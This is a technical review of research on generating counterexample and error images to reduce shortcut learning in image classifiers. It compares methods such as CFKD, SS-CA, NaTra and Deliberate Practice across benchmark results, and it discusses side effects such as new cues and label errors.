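A classifier can also help to make the images that contradict its shortcut. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of people around it.

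For each training image, the method chooses a different class and uses a diffusion model to alter the image until the classifier predicts that class. A "teacher", which can be a person or a program, compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with the original label. The method then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

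Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair partly by whether the person is a woman. The program starts with an image of a blond woman and searches for a version that the classifier labels "not blond", which may show a blond man. The teacher keeps the label "blond" because the hair is still blond. The result is a conflict image of a kind that is rare in CelebA. If the program had darkened the hair instead, the classifier's new prediction would have been correct. According to the paper's text, images with a changed core feature also join the training set, with the new label, but the pseudocode adds only images whose core feature stayed the same.

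Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by counting how often the teacher agrees that the core feature, here the hair, has changed. They don't rely on validation images because those may contain the same cue. If the classifier has stopped using the shortcut, changing its prediction should require changing the hair.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was an "oracle", another network trained on additional data without the artificial link between cue and class. Bender and colleagues used five datasets:

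- Square, in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling, made from CelebA portraits with a copyright tag as the cue.
- Blond, also from CelebA, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17, microscope images of tissue that may contain cancer, with differences between hospitals as the cue.
- Follicles, 1,507 images of rat ovaries, in which the label depends on the layers of cells around an egg and the cue is the follicle's size.

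The first four had 1,000 training images each and a strong link between cue and class. The table shows average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, which is a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random diffusion edits | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
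| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

RR-ClArC uses explanations of the network's decisions to discourage it from responding to the cue. It did better than CFKD on Camelyon17, but CFKD led on the other four datasets. On Square and Smiling, CFKD also worked when the cue always matched the class, so there were no images where the two conflicted to reweight.

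The competing methods received perfect group labels, which Bender and colleagues argue put CFKD at a disadvantage, but CFKD had an oracle that had learned from data without the shortcut. CFKD improved accuracy even when the training data had no link between cue and class. The researchers attribute this to other, unknown cues, but the oracle may also have passed on general knowledge of the task. Random edits made with the same diffusion model helped much less, but the oracle did not judge them. A better matched control would have the oracle label an equal number of randomly edited images.

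The oracle is also unrealistic, since anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. Bender and colleagues therefore tried other teachers on Square, with a weaker link between cue and class. The classifier improved with a human teacher and also with a program that knew where the core feature was. With a teacher that judged at random, it performed no better than chance, so the extra images alone did not produce the benefit. The researchers consider a human teacher impractical when the method needs judgements on thousands of images.

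The method used to alter the images also affects accuracy. The results in the table come from SCE, the researchers' own method. With FastDiME, average accuracy was 88.1% on Square but only 50.8% on Camelyon17, lower than the original classifier's 55.3%. The researchers say that the alternatives to SCE often fail to reach the target class, produce too little variety, or favour changes to small features.

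CFKD can also help a network that has already learned good features. Bender and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier on top of UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images. It raised average accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, while Deep Feature Reweighting reached 73.6%.

### Weakening the regions a classifier relies on

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of a classifier that uses only one of several good clues. If it recognises a swan only by its head, it may fail when the head is hidden, even though a person could still identify the bird by its neck and wings. The paper's method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA), weakens the decisive part of a training image so that the network has to learn from the rest.

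The program divides an image into regions and picks a rival class from those the classifier ranks as most likely, such as "coot" for a goose. It then selects regions one at a time, choosing the one that most shifts the prediction from goose to coot when removed along with those already selected. The score used to choose regions also favours those that look like a goose, and not a coot, when shown alone. The search stops when the prediction changes or after a set number of steps.

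Next, the program fills the selected regions with a mixture of three versions of the image: one with the fine detail removed, one blurred, and one reduced to its average colour. It measures the effect with the margin,

m = score of the true class − highest score of any other class,

and keeps the new image only if the margin has fallen but is still positive. The classifier must therefore still label the image correctly, so SS-CA trains on near misses instead of errors. The image automatically keeps its original label, and nobody checks whether the object is still recognisable. Training then minimises

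loss on original images + λ × loss on altered images,

with λ set to 0.03 in the best configuration.

Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-S, which contains sketches. The table compares ordinary training with SS-CA for the networks trained on the full ImageNet.

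| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.44% → 77.14% | 31.63% → 49.67% | 33.94% → 38.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.01% → 81.49% | 37.05% → 40.76% | 25.07% → 26.74% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.01% → 78.93% | 36.79% → 38.42% | 25.72% → 26.78% |

Two earlier methods that choose regions with heat maps changed each of these figures by less than 0.3 points. SS-CA's gains were much larger but varied widely between networks. For CLIP, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, so the 18-point gain on ImageNet-R must come from using those features differently.

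Choosing better regions explains little of that gain. Without the three-way filling, SS-CA raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 31.63% to 34.77%, and adding the filling raised it to 49.67%. Removing detail from parts of an image may teach a classifier to rely less on texture, which would help with paintings and cartoons regardless of which regions the program chose. Applying the same filling to random regions would test this, but the published comparison does not include this control.

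SS-CA also cannot distinguish a core feature from a spurious cue. Suppose a classifier uses both the bird and the water to recognise waterbirds. If the program blurs the water, training encourages the classifier to use the bird. If it blurs the bird and the classifier still predicts "waterbird" because of the water, the image passes the test and training strengthens the shortcut. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S mainly change image style and do not isolate a known background cue, so the results do not show which effect is larger.

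## Does training on generated errors improve accuracy on real photographs?

Researchers could test this directly by retraining three copies of the same classifier, each with an equal number of added images of one kind: generated errors, generated images that the classifier already labels correctly, or new real photographs. They would then compare the accuracy of these copies, and of one with no added images, on real photographs.

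A full test would compare training on generated images that the classifier gets wrong with training on matched generated images that it gets right, and with training on newly collected real photographs. If the errors help more than the correctly classified images, the benefit comes from the classifier's mistakes and not just from having more pictures. The comparison with real photographs tests whether generating images is better than collecting them. People would also need to check the generated images' labels. Each of the main experiments includes only part of this comparison.

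### Generated images that classifiers get right

*ImageNet-D* built its test set by combining 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Stable Diffusion generated images of these combinations from prompts such as one describing a backpack in a wheat field. A CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled about 94–96% of the images correctly. *ImageNet-D* kept only those that all four surrogate classifiers (three CLIP models and a ResNet-50) got wrong. People then removed unclear or incorrect images, leaving 4,835.

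Generated images selected because they fooled surrogate models also fool other models. A CLIP ViT-B/16 that was not used in the selection labelled only 21.9% of ImageNet-D correctly. Errors on real photographs transferred even more strongly, with the same model correctly labelling 11.09% of the ImageNet photographs that had fooled the surrogates.

For the training experiment, however, the researchers used generated images that the surrogates had labelled correctly. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for ten more passes on ImageNet plus 111,098 of these images. Another copy received ImageNet photographs in place of the generated images, with the same number per class.

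| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| Generated images the surrogates got right | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

ObjectNet is the most informative test because it contains real photographs that thousands of workers took of objects in varied settings. The generated images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 4.61 points, compared with 3.27 for the ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet itself, the photographs raised accuracy more.

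The ImageNet photographs make a weak real-image comparison because the training set already included ImageNet, so the added photographs were probably repeats. Repeats would have given the 113 classes more weight without showing the network anything new. New photographs might have helped more.

The largest gain is on ImageNet-D, where accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.86%. The training images and the ImageNet-D test images come from the same generator and the same kinds of prompt, so the network may partly have learned how Stable Diffusion renders these objects. The researchers did not test training on the errors themselves. The ResNet-18 may still have misclassified some of the training images, since it is weaker than the surrogates.

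### Errors made with GANs

Researchers were already training on generated errors before diffusion models became common. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, used StyleGAN, a GAN with separate variables for broad style and fine detail. Their program changes these variables until the classifier mislabels the picture, usually within 2 to 10 steps. A step that changes the style is

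y ← y − ε sign(∇ J(F(g(y, η)), ℓ)).

Here y holds the style variables and η the detail variables, g is the generator, and F is the classifier. J is the loss for ℓ, the class to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability, and ε is the step size. Each step therefore makes that class more probable. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of unaltered and altered images.

Poursaeed and colleagues report that training on their generated errors improved accuracy on unaltered images. Training on errors from Song and colleagues' earlier GAN method lowered it. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that the earlier method produces worse images because it requires two classifiers to disagree about each one. Both methods fool classifiers, so a method's success at fooling them does not predict whether its images will be useful for training.

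*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) proposes a related approach that uses a learned model to generate natural variations, such as changes in lighting, and trains a classifier on them.

*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) compares its method, NaTra, with random edits. NaTra converts a real photograph into StyleGAN's latent codes and finds directions that each change one attribute, such as the lighting or the angle of a face. It moves the codes in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and keeps the edited images that change the prediction. The classifier then trains on these images with the original photographs' labels. The control adds random noise to the latent codes instead.

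| Task | Original classifier | Random edits | NaTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 96.82% | 97.12% | 98.11% |
| Gender | 90.32% | 91.56% | 93.10% |
| Smiling | 84.16% | 86.12% | 86.33% |
| Age | 79.76% | 81.79% | 80.18% |
| Identity | 75.87% | 76.16% | 77.02% |
| Cats | 92.36% | 93.25% | 94.15% |
| Cars | 90.10% | 90.69% | 92.86% |

Across the seven tasks, random edits raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 points and NaTra raised it by 1.8, so more than half of NaTra's gain did not depend on finding edits that fool the classifier. NaTra did worse than random edits on age, possibly because some edits made a person look older or younger while the label stayed the same.

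Even the remaining advantage may not come entirely from the errors, because NaTra also sets a separate limit on the size of each image's edit. Without these limits, it beat random edits on only five of the seven tasks. In the paper's text, NaTra leads standard adversarial training by about 8%, but in the published accuracies its lead is at most 2.25 points.

### Prompts that raise the classifier's loss

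SafeFix starts from a named attribute, but a program can also search for difficult images without a diagnosis. Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, search for a prompt whose images the classifier gets wrong. The prompt is a list of adjustable numbers that takes the place of words. The search looks for

c* = the prompt c with the highest average loss L(f(g(y, c)), y),

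where g(y, c) is the image that Stable Diffusion makes for label y and prompt c, and f is the classifier.

The experiment used a version of Waterbirds with 1,139 training images, in which the background always matched the bird. Stable Diffusion generated a new background around each bird while a mask kept the bird unchanged, so the label stayed correct. The control used the same number of images, generated with the neutral prompt "nature". The test set had both kinds of bird on both kinds of background.

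The loss-raising prompts did about as well as the neutral one with few added images, but worse with more. Yeo and colleagues explain that the prompts produced images in strange styles, which the classifier mislabeled but which looked nothing like the test images.

Their choice of prompts may also have created a new shortcut. They found four prompts for waterbirds and four others for landbirds, so each strange style always appeared with the same class. A network could learn to classify images by style rather than by the bird. The neutral prompt gave both classes similar backgrounds, which would weaken the original shortcut.

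The results improved when the researchers added a second term to the search that pulled the prompts towards text descriptions of the test backgrounds. The images then tended to show waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the combinations missing from training. With few added images, this version beat all the other generation methods. High loss was useful here when it led to realistic images in which the bird and background conflicted.

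The researchers also prepared a reference set of 839 conflict images from the original dataset, so this experiment is close to the full three-way comparison. However, the test images are composites rather than unedited photographs.

#### Wildlife photographs

Yeo and colleagues also used iWildCam, a collection of real photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The classifier had to recognise animals at two locations that were not in its training set. When the researchers searched for images that raised the loss, Stable Diffusion sometimes added another animal, such as an elephant beside a giraffe, so the original label no longer fitted. They therefore searched instead for images that made the classifier uncertain.

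These images were more useful than ones from neutral prompts. They also worked well in small numbers. Using fewer of them lowered accuracy by 1–3 points, compared with 9 points for images from prompts based only on a description of the test conditions.

The table shows results for a version that also steered the images towards the test locations, using 64 unlabelled photographs from each location by day and by night.

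| Generated images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Steered with the ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Steered with the ViT-B/16 | 83.87% | 77.21% |

Which network had guided the images hardly mattered for the ResNet-50, which gained about 11 points from either steered set, but the vision transformer gained only from images made with its own feedback. This version combines information about what the test locations look like with the classifier's uncertainty, so part of the improvement must come from the information about the locations.

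#### Depth estimation

Loss-raising prompts were more successful in another task, estimating how far each part of a scene is from the camera. Training on images generated from these prompts reduced one network's error on artificially distorted images from 4.93 to 4.36. The error was 5.03 with images from the neutral prompt "room" and 4.15 with style transfer, a simpler method that repaints the training images without a diffusion model.

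### Comparing loss with uncertainty

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification*, compared the two kinds of steering directly. They wanted to improve classifiers whose training data contains very few photographs of some classes. They first trained a classifier on the real photographs and used its feedback to guide a diffusion model. They then trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. The guidance is

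score = ∇ log p(x) + γ ∇ log p(y | x) + ω ∇ C(x, y),

where x is the image, y is its intended class, and γ sets how strongly the diffusion model follows that class. C measures how useful the image should be to the classifier f, and ω sets the strength of that push. Two of the measures they tried were:

- loss: C = −log f(y | x), the cross-entropy loss for the intended class.
- uncertainty: C = −Σ f(k | x) log f(k | x), summed over all classes k. This quantity is called entropy, and it is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes.

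A classifier can be confidently wrong, so guidance towards high entropy may miss conflict images that it misclassifies with confidence. Suppose a classifier gives a waterbird on land a 2% probability of being a waterbird and a 98% probability of being a landbird. The loss is 3.9 but the entropy is only 0.10. If it gives each class 50%, the loss and the entropy are both 0.69. Guidance towards high loss therefore favours the confident mistake over the undecided case, and guidance towards high entropy does the reverse.

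The researchers tested both on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training photographs per class. They generated enough images to bring every class up to 1,300. The table shows accuracy on real validation photographs. It also shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the generated images and those photographs, where a lower score means they are more alike.

| Generated images | All classes | Classes with under 20 photographs | FID |
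|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 60.16% | 54.79% | 13.63 |
| Guided towards high loss | 62.19% | 54.78% | 18.48 |
| Guided towards uncertainty | 65.7% | 57.7% | 21.36 |

Raising the loss improved average accuracy by 2 points but did not improve accuracy on the rarest classes, while raising uncertainty improved both. Training on the images that least resembled the real photographs produced the best classifier, so this measure of resemblance is a poor guide to how useful images are for training.

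A test on NICO++ is closer to the problem of shortcuts. The dataset has photographs of 60 kinds of animal and object in six contexts, such as grass, water and autumn, and some combinations never occur in training. The researchers generated 229,000 images to give every combination the same number of images. Worst-group accuracy was 35.0% for a classifier trained only on the real photographs and 43.3% for the best earlier method without generated images. With generated images, it was 32.66% when they were unguided, 45.60% when they were guided towards high loss and 49.20% when they were guided towards uncertainty.

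The 13-point lead of loss guidance over unguided images is among the best evidence that a classifier's mistakes can guide useful image generation. But the guided images also drew on a real photograph of the class, while the paper describes the unguided baseline as using text prompts alone, so some of the gain may come from the photograph. The strength of guidance also matters. A setting slightly above the best one reduced the score for uncertainty guidance from 49.20% to 42.10%.

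It is also unclear how many of the loss-guided images were generated errors, because the researchers do not report how many the classifier mislabelled, and guidance can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. Some images may not have shown the intended class, since the sample images of chameleons become less recognisable as ω increases. The researchers also did not compare the generated images with an equal number of new real photographs.

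### The Deliberate Practice experiments

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues developed the uncertainty version into Deliberate Practice in 2025. The earlier method collects feedback once, from a finished classifier. Deliberate Practice generates new images throughout training and needs no real training photographs:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates an initial set of images from class names, and the classifier starts training on them.
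2. The program regularly checks the classifier's accuracy on real validation photographs.
3. If accuracy has not improved after a set number of checks, Stable Diffusion generates more images, with guidance towards those that make the current classifier uncertain.
4. The program adds these images to the training set and training continues. The cycle repeats until a final phase with a falling learning rate and no new images.

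Like NatADiff, the method bases its guidance on an estimate of the finished image.

#### Guided and unguided images

The cleanest comparison uses ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With the same final number of images and the same amount of training, accuracy on real validation photographs was 68.04% with guidance and 61.58% without it. The gap was similar on ImageNet-100's real training photographs, which the classifier had not seen (69.25% with guidance and 63.09% without).

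This improvement comes from the guidance, because adding images during training without guidance gave almost the same results as generating them all at the start. Yeo and colleagues found something similar in depth estimation, where eight rounds of searching and retraining ended at about the same error as one round with the same total number of images.

Accuracy on ImageNet-100 peaked at a middle guidance setting and fell when guidance was stronger. The researchers think that stronger guidance selects misleading outliers. Accuracy also fell when they generated a large pool of images and kept only the most uncertain ones. Using guidance to generate uncertain images directly took about a fifth as much computation as this filtering, even though each guided image took 1.82 times as long to make.

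On the full ImageNet, training on 640,000 generated images gave 47.9% accuracy, while training on 10 million unguided images gave 45.6%. Half of the 640,000 were guided, and the other half were unguided images from the initial set. Guided images can therefore replace a much larger number of unguided ones.

#### Results on real and altered test images

The paper also compares Deliberate Practice with a classifier that another team trained on 64 million unguided images, and with one trained on real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs similar to the original test set.

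| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real photographs | 82.6% | 70.9% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 64 million unguided images | 54% | 46.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
| Deliberate Practice, 6.5 million | 54.1% | 48.5% | 34.7% | 56.0% | 12.3% |
| Deliberate Practice, 9.1 million | 55.1% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

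The paper's headline figure is eight times fewer images. In the table, Deliberate Practice matched the other team's accuracy with about ten times fewer images and exceeded it by about one percentage point with seven times fewer. The two teams' methods may differ in other ways, so the equal-size comparison on ImageNet-100 is better evidence that the guidance helps.

Training on real photographs gave far higher accuracy on ordinary photographs than training on generated images. On ImageNet-A, the collection of natural errors, accuracy was 29.4% with real photographs and 13.4% with generated images. Deliberate Practice improved on unguided generation by 4 points on ImageNet-A, but generated images were still not a substitute for real ones.

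The classifier trained on real photographs did worse on sketches and on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Guidance accounts for less than half of the advantage from generated images on ImageNet-R, since the classifier trained on unguided images already scored 52.5%. The generated images may have included more artistic styles, because diffusion models often produce drawings even when the prompt does not ask for them, as the researchers had found with toucans in their earlier study.

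On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice was also more accurate than an earlier unguided method on ImageNet-A (25.9% compared with 17.1%), and it used 1.9 million images rather than 6.5 million. It was less accurate on ImageNet-V2 (66.3% compared with 72.3%), so better accuracy on one shifted test set does not guarantee better accuracy on another.

#### How far the results apply to errors

The classifier mislabelled some of the new images when the program added them. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues found that it had made fewer mistakes on these images earlier in training, which supports their advice to keep updating the selection. The guided images for "school bus" first had unusual colours, and later unusual shapes and viewpoints.

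The researchers did not train separately on images the classifier got wrong and images it got right with low confidence. The experiment therefore shows that uncertain images are more useful than ordinary generated ones, but it does not show that errors are more useful. Each classifier learned from only real or only generated images, so the experiment also does not test whether adding generated errors to real photographs works better than adding more photographs.

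### Which comparisons the experiments include

None of these experiments used images from AdvDiff or NatADiff. The table shows how the main training experiments compare with the full test.

| Experiment | Generated errors | Ordinary generated images | Extra real images | Tested on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet-D* | No | Yes, correctly labelled by the surrogates | Yes, but probably repeats | Yes |
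| NaTra, Wang and colleagues | Yes, edited photographs | Random edits | No | Yes |
| Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues | Images from loss-raising prompts | Images from a neutral prompt | Conflict images from the original dataset | No, birds pasted onto scenes |
| iWildCam, Yeo and colleagues | No, uncertain images | Images from neutral prompts | No | Yes |
| Feedback guidance, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | Loss-guided images, not all necessarily errors | Unguided images | No | Yes |
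| Deliberate Practice, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues | No, uncertain images | Unguided images | Only as a separate training set | Yes |

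## What can get worse when a classifier is trained on its errors?

Training on errors can fix the failures it targets but make a classifier worse in other ways. The classifier may start relying on a different cue, pick up features specific to generated images, learn from wrong labels, or lose accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one known cue, but most photographs contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study two cues at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. Both mismatch the car in only about 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%).

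The table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when a cue is misleading, compared with accuracy on the usual mix of images.

| Method | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, errors collected after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
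| Just Train Twice, errors collected after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The methods that target one cue reduced reliance on it but increased reliance on the other. For Just Train Twice, the affected cue depended on when the researchers collected the errors. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its errors mainly revealed reliance on the background. After two passes, its predictions matched each cue about 71% of the time, and its errors revealed reliance on the object better than they had after one pass.

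Even so, every method in the table reduced the drop on images where both cues were misleading, so the classifiers did not exchange one shortcut for an equally harmful one.

Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet itself, a watermark in Chinese characters on many of the training photographs of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every validation photograph lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

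The evidence that one cue replaces another is weaker on ImageNet. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with ordinary training, 36 with Learning from Failure, and 32 with Just Train Twice. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the gaps between ordinary training and these two methods amount to three photographs and one photograph, respectively. The measure of reliance on backgrounds rose by less than half a point for both methods.

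The researchers' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known cue, using images in which that cue has been altered. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and uses that estimate to weight the layers' outputs. On ImageNet, this reduced the accuracy drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The method does not need a cue label for each image, but someone has to know which cues to alter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that tests for known shortcuts cannot show that a classifier is using meaningful features instead of some other shortcut.

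### Why removing a cue can cause new errors

A spurious cue that happens to be right can cancel out one that is wrong. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, describes this with a linear model in which the classifier is right when

s_core + (sum of s over cues that agree with the label) − (sum of s over cues that conflict with it) > 0.

A feature's strength, s, is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the feature agrees with the label. Training on images in which a cue varies at random removes that cue's term.

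Suppose the bird photographs from the earlier example also have a watermark that agrees with the label 80% of the time. The shape favours its class by 9 to 1, the background by 19 to 1 and the watermark by 4 to 1. For a waterbird on land with the usual waterbird watermark, the odds are 9 × 4 to 19, or about 1.9 to 1 in favour of the right class. If training removes the watermark's influence, the odds become 9 to 19 and the classifier gets the photograph wrong. Removing the background's influence would have been better, because the shape outweighs the watermark even when the watermark is misleading.

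In this model, covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on individual groups. Alavi tested this prediction by adding a watermark to Waterbirds-style composites of real photographs. When training varied only the background, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. When it varied only the watermark, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with varied backgrounds, to 85.8% with varied watermarks and to 98.2% with both.

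The damage was much greater in a test that added eight artificial cues to photographs of cats and dogs. Training that varied four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where the only misleading cues were among the other four.

### Training on generated images alone

Newer image generators produce more convincing pictures, but those pictures can be worse for training classifiers. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each generator, they made 100,000 images from the names of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those images alone and tested it on real photographs.

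Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, reached 45.5% accuracy, but those trained on images from Qwen-Image, from 2025, reached only 9.9%. Training on the same number of real photographs gave 73.0%. Accuracy did not fall steadily with newer generators, since it was 10.3% with SDXL Turbo, from 2023, and 39.4% with Stable Diffusion 3.0, from 2024.

The networks had learned their training sets well. On new images from the same generator, the network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures scored 97.9% and the one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's scored 79.6%. Adamkiewicz and colleagues give two main explanations for the poor results on photographs:

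- **A narrow range of images.** Given only a class name, newer generators often put the object in the centre against a plain or blurred background. Their images cover only a small part of the variety found in real photographs.
- **Poor texture and fine detail.** Networks that saw only depth maps, which preserve shape but remove colour and texture, came closer to the results of real training data than networks that saw only small patches. Compressing real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoding them again was enough to lower accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%. For networks that saw only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

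Prompts that described individual real photographs in two or three sentences made the generated images more varied and improved accuracy, but had little effect on texture. Writing these prompts also requires a collection of real photographs, which generated images are often meant to replace.

These results do not show that adding generated images to real ones is harmful. The real photographs still supply realistic texture and variety, and several experiments described earlier improved accuracy by combining the two. The gains may be limited if the generated images are too easy to classify. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers recognised generated examples more reliably than matched real ones.

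### When "generated" becomes a cue

Mixing real and generated images creates a different problem if the network can tell them apart. Adding 900 generated conflict images to the bird dataset's 950 matching and 50 conflict photographs would balance it, so that the background matches the label exactly half the time. But a network could learn to predict the class the background suggests in real photographs and the other class in generated images. This rule is right on 1,850 of the 1,900 training images, or 97.4%, but wrong on all 50 real conflict photographs.

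In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove that adding generated images to a biased dataset cannot remove every link of this kind, because the real photographs keep their original bias. They propose training the network first on a balanced set of generated images, then on the real ones.

They compared the approaches on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds in which the scene is the cue. Each approach used the same number of generated images.

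| Training images | Worst-group accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Real mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9% |
| Real, with generated images filling the rare groups | 59.5% |
| Balanced generated set first, then real | 72.6% |

Mixing still worked much better than using no generated images. The new cue therefore reduced the benefit but did not cancel it.

Pretraining on generated images also helps for reasons unrelated to balancing the groups. On celebrity portraits, pretraining on balanced generated images raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 82.3%. Generated images with the same bias as the real ones achieved nearly half of that gain, raising accuracy to 69.6%.

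The problem is most severe when some classes have only generated training images and others only real ones. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) studies networks that learn new classes from photographs while generated images stand in for the old classes. These networks labelled most real photographs of old classes as new classes. The paper proposes using classes with both kinds of image to estimate how the features of real and generated images differ, then weakening that difference in all classes.

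### Conditioning on real photographs

An image generator can be given a real photograph along with a class name. This keeps its output closer to real images but can make it less varied. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation* (Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano, 2025) therefore alters the photograph's features before generation. Its best version combines the CLIP features of two photographs from the same class, randomly sets about 40% of the resulting numbers to zero, and passes the result to a version of Stable Diffusion.

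They tested the method on 90 classes from ImageNet-LT, training on equal shares of real and generated images. Accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 63.0% when the generator used unaltered photographs. For classes with few photographs, the figures were 63.5% and 55.3%. Weaker guidance towards the prompt, which makes the images more varied, raised overall accuracy to 73.3%. The benefit was smaller on the full dataset, where accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 58.9% in an earlier experiment that used unaltered photographs and 57.9% in one that used only text.

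These experiments concern rare classes, not shortcuts. Given a photograph of a waterbird over water, the generator would probably make more images of waterbirds over water. The researchers would also have to change the background to weaken it as a cue.

### Wrong labels

A set of collected errors also includes mislabelled images. In the bird example, mislabelled images made up 1% of the training set but 17% of the errors. Generated errors can have wrong labels too. In NatADiff's user study, people chose the target class instead of the intended one in 7% of cases.

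Alavi replaced the bird in some of the edited training images with one of the other class but kept the old label. When training varied only the background, making this change in 5% of the images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark usually still agreed with the given label, so these images trained the network to rely on the watermark more than the bird.

In the linear model, if one cue remains, the tolerable share of wrong edits is

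(p − ρ) / (2p − 1),

where p is how often the core feature agrees with the label and ρ is how often the remaining cue does. With p at 90% and ρ at 80%, the limit is 12.5%. If no cue remains, ρ is effectively 50% and the limit rises to 50%. Unequal classes lower these limits. For the watermarked birds, Alavi calculated limits of 3% with only the background varied and 21% with both cues varied, which roughly matched where accuracy collapsed. But the correction for class size came after the original predictions, 10% and 50%, had proved too optimistic.

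Checking a small sample can prevent much of this harm. An audit of 50 edits was enough to reject the bird swaps, since all 50 had changed the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

#### Training near a true change of class

A correct label can also become wrong if training changes the image and keeps the label. Adversarial training makes small changes, within a distance ε of each original image, and keeps the labels. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) studied training images that need only a small change to become a different class. They used a diffusion model to make 20 altered versions, two for each class, of each of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

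Adversarially trained networks were more likely to misclassify a training image if its altered versions were close to it. This distance accounted for 39% of the variation in the networks' confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on SVHN. The networks also tended to give the altered images the original images' labels, so they had learned to ignore some changes that determine an image's class.

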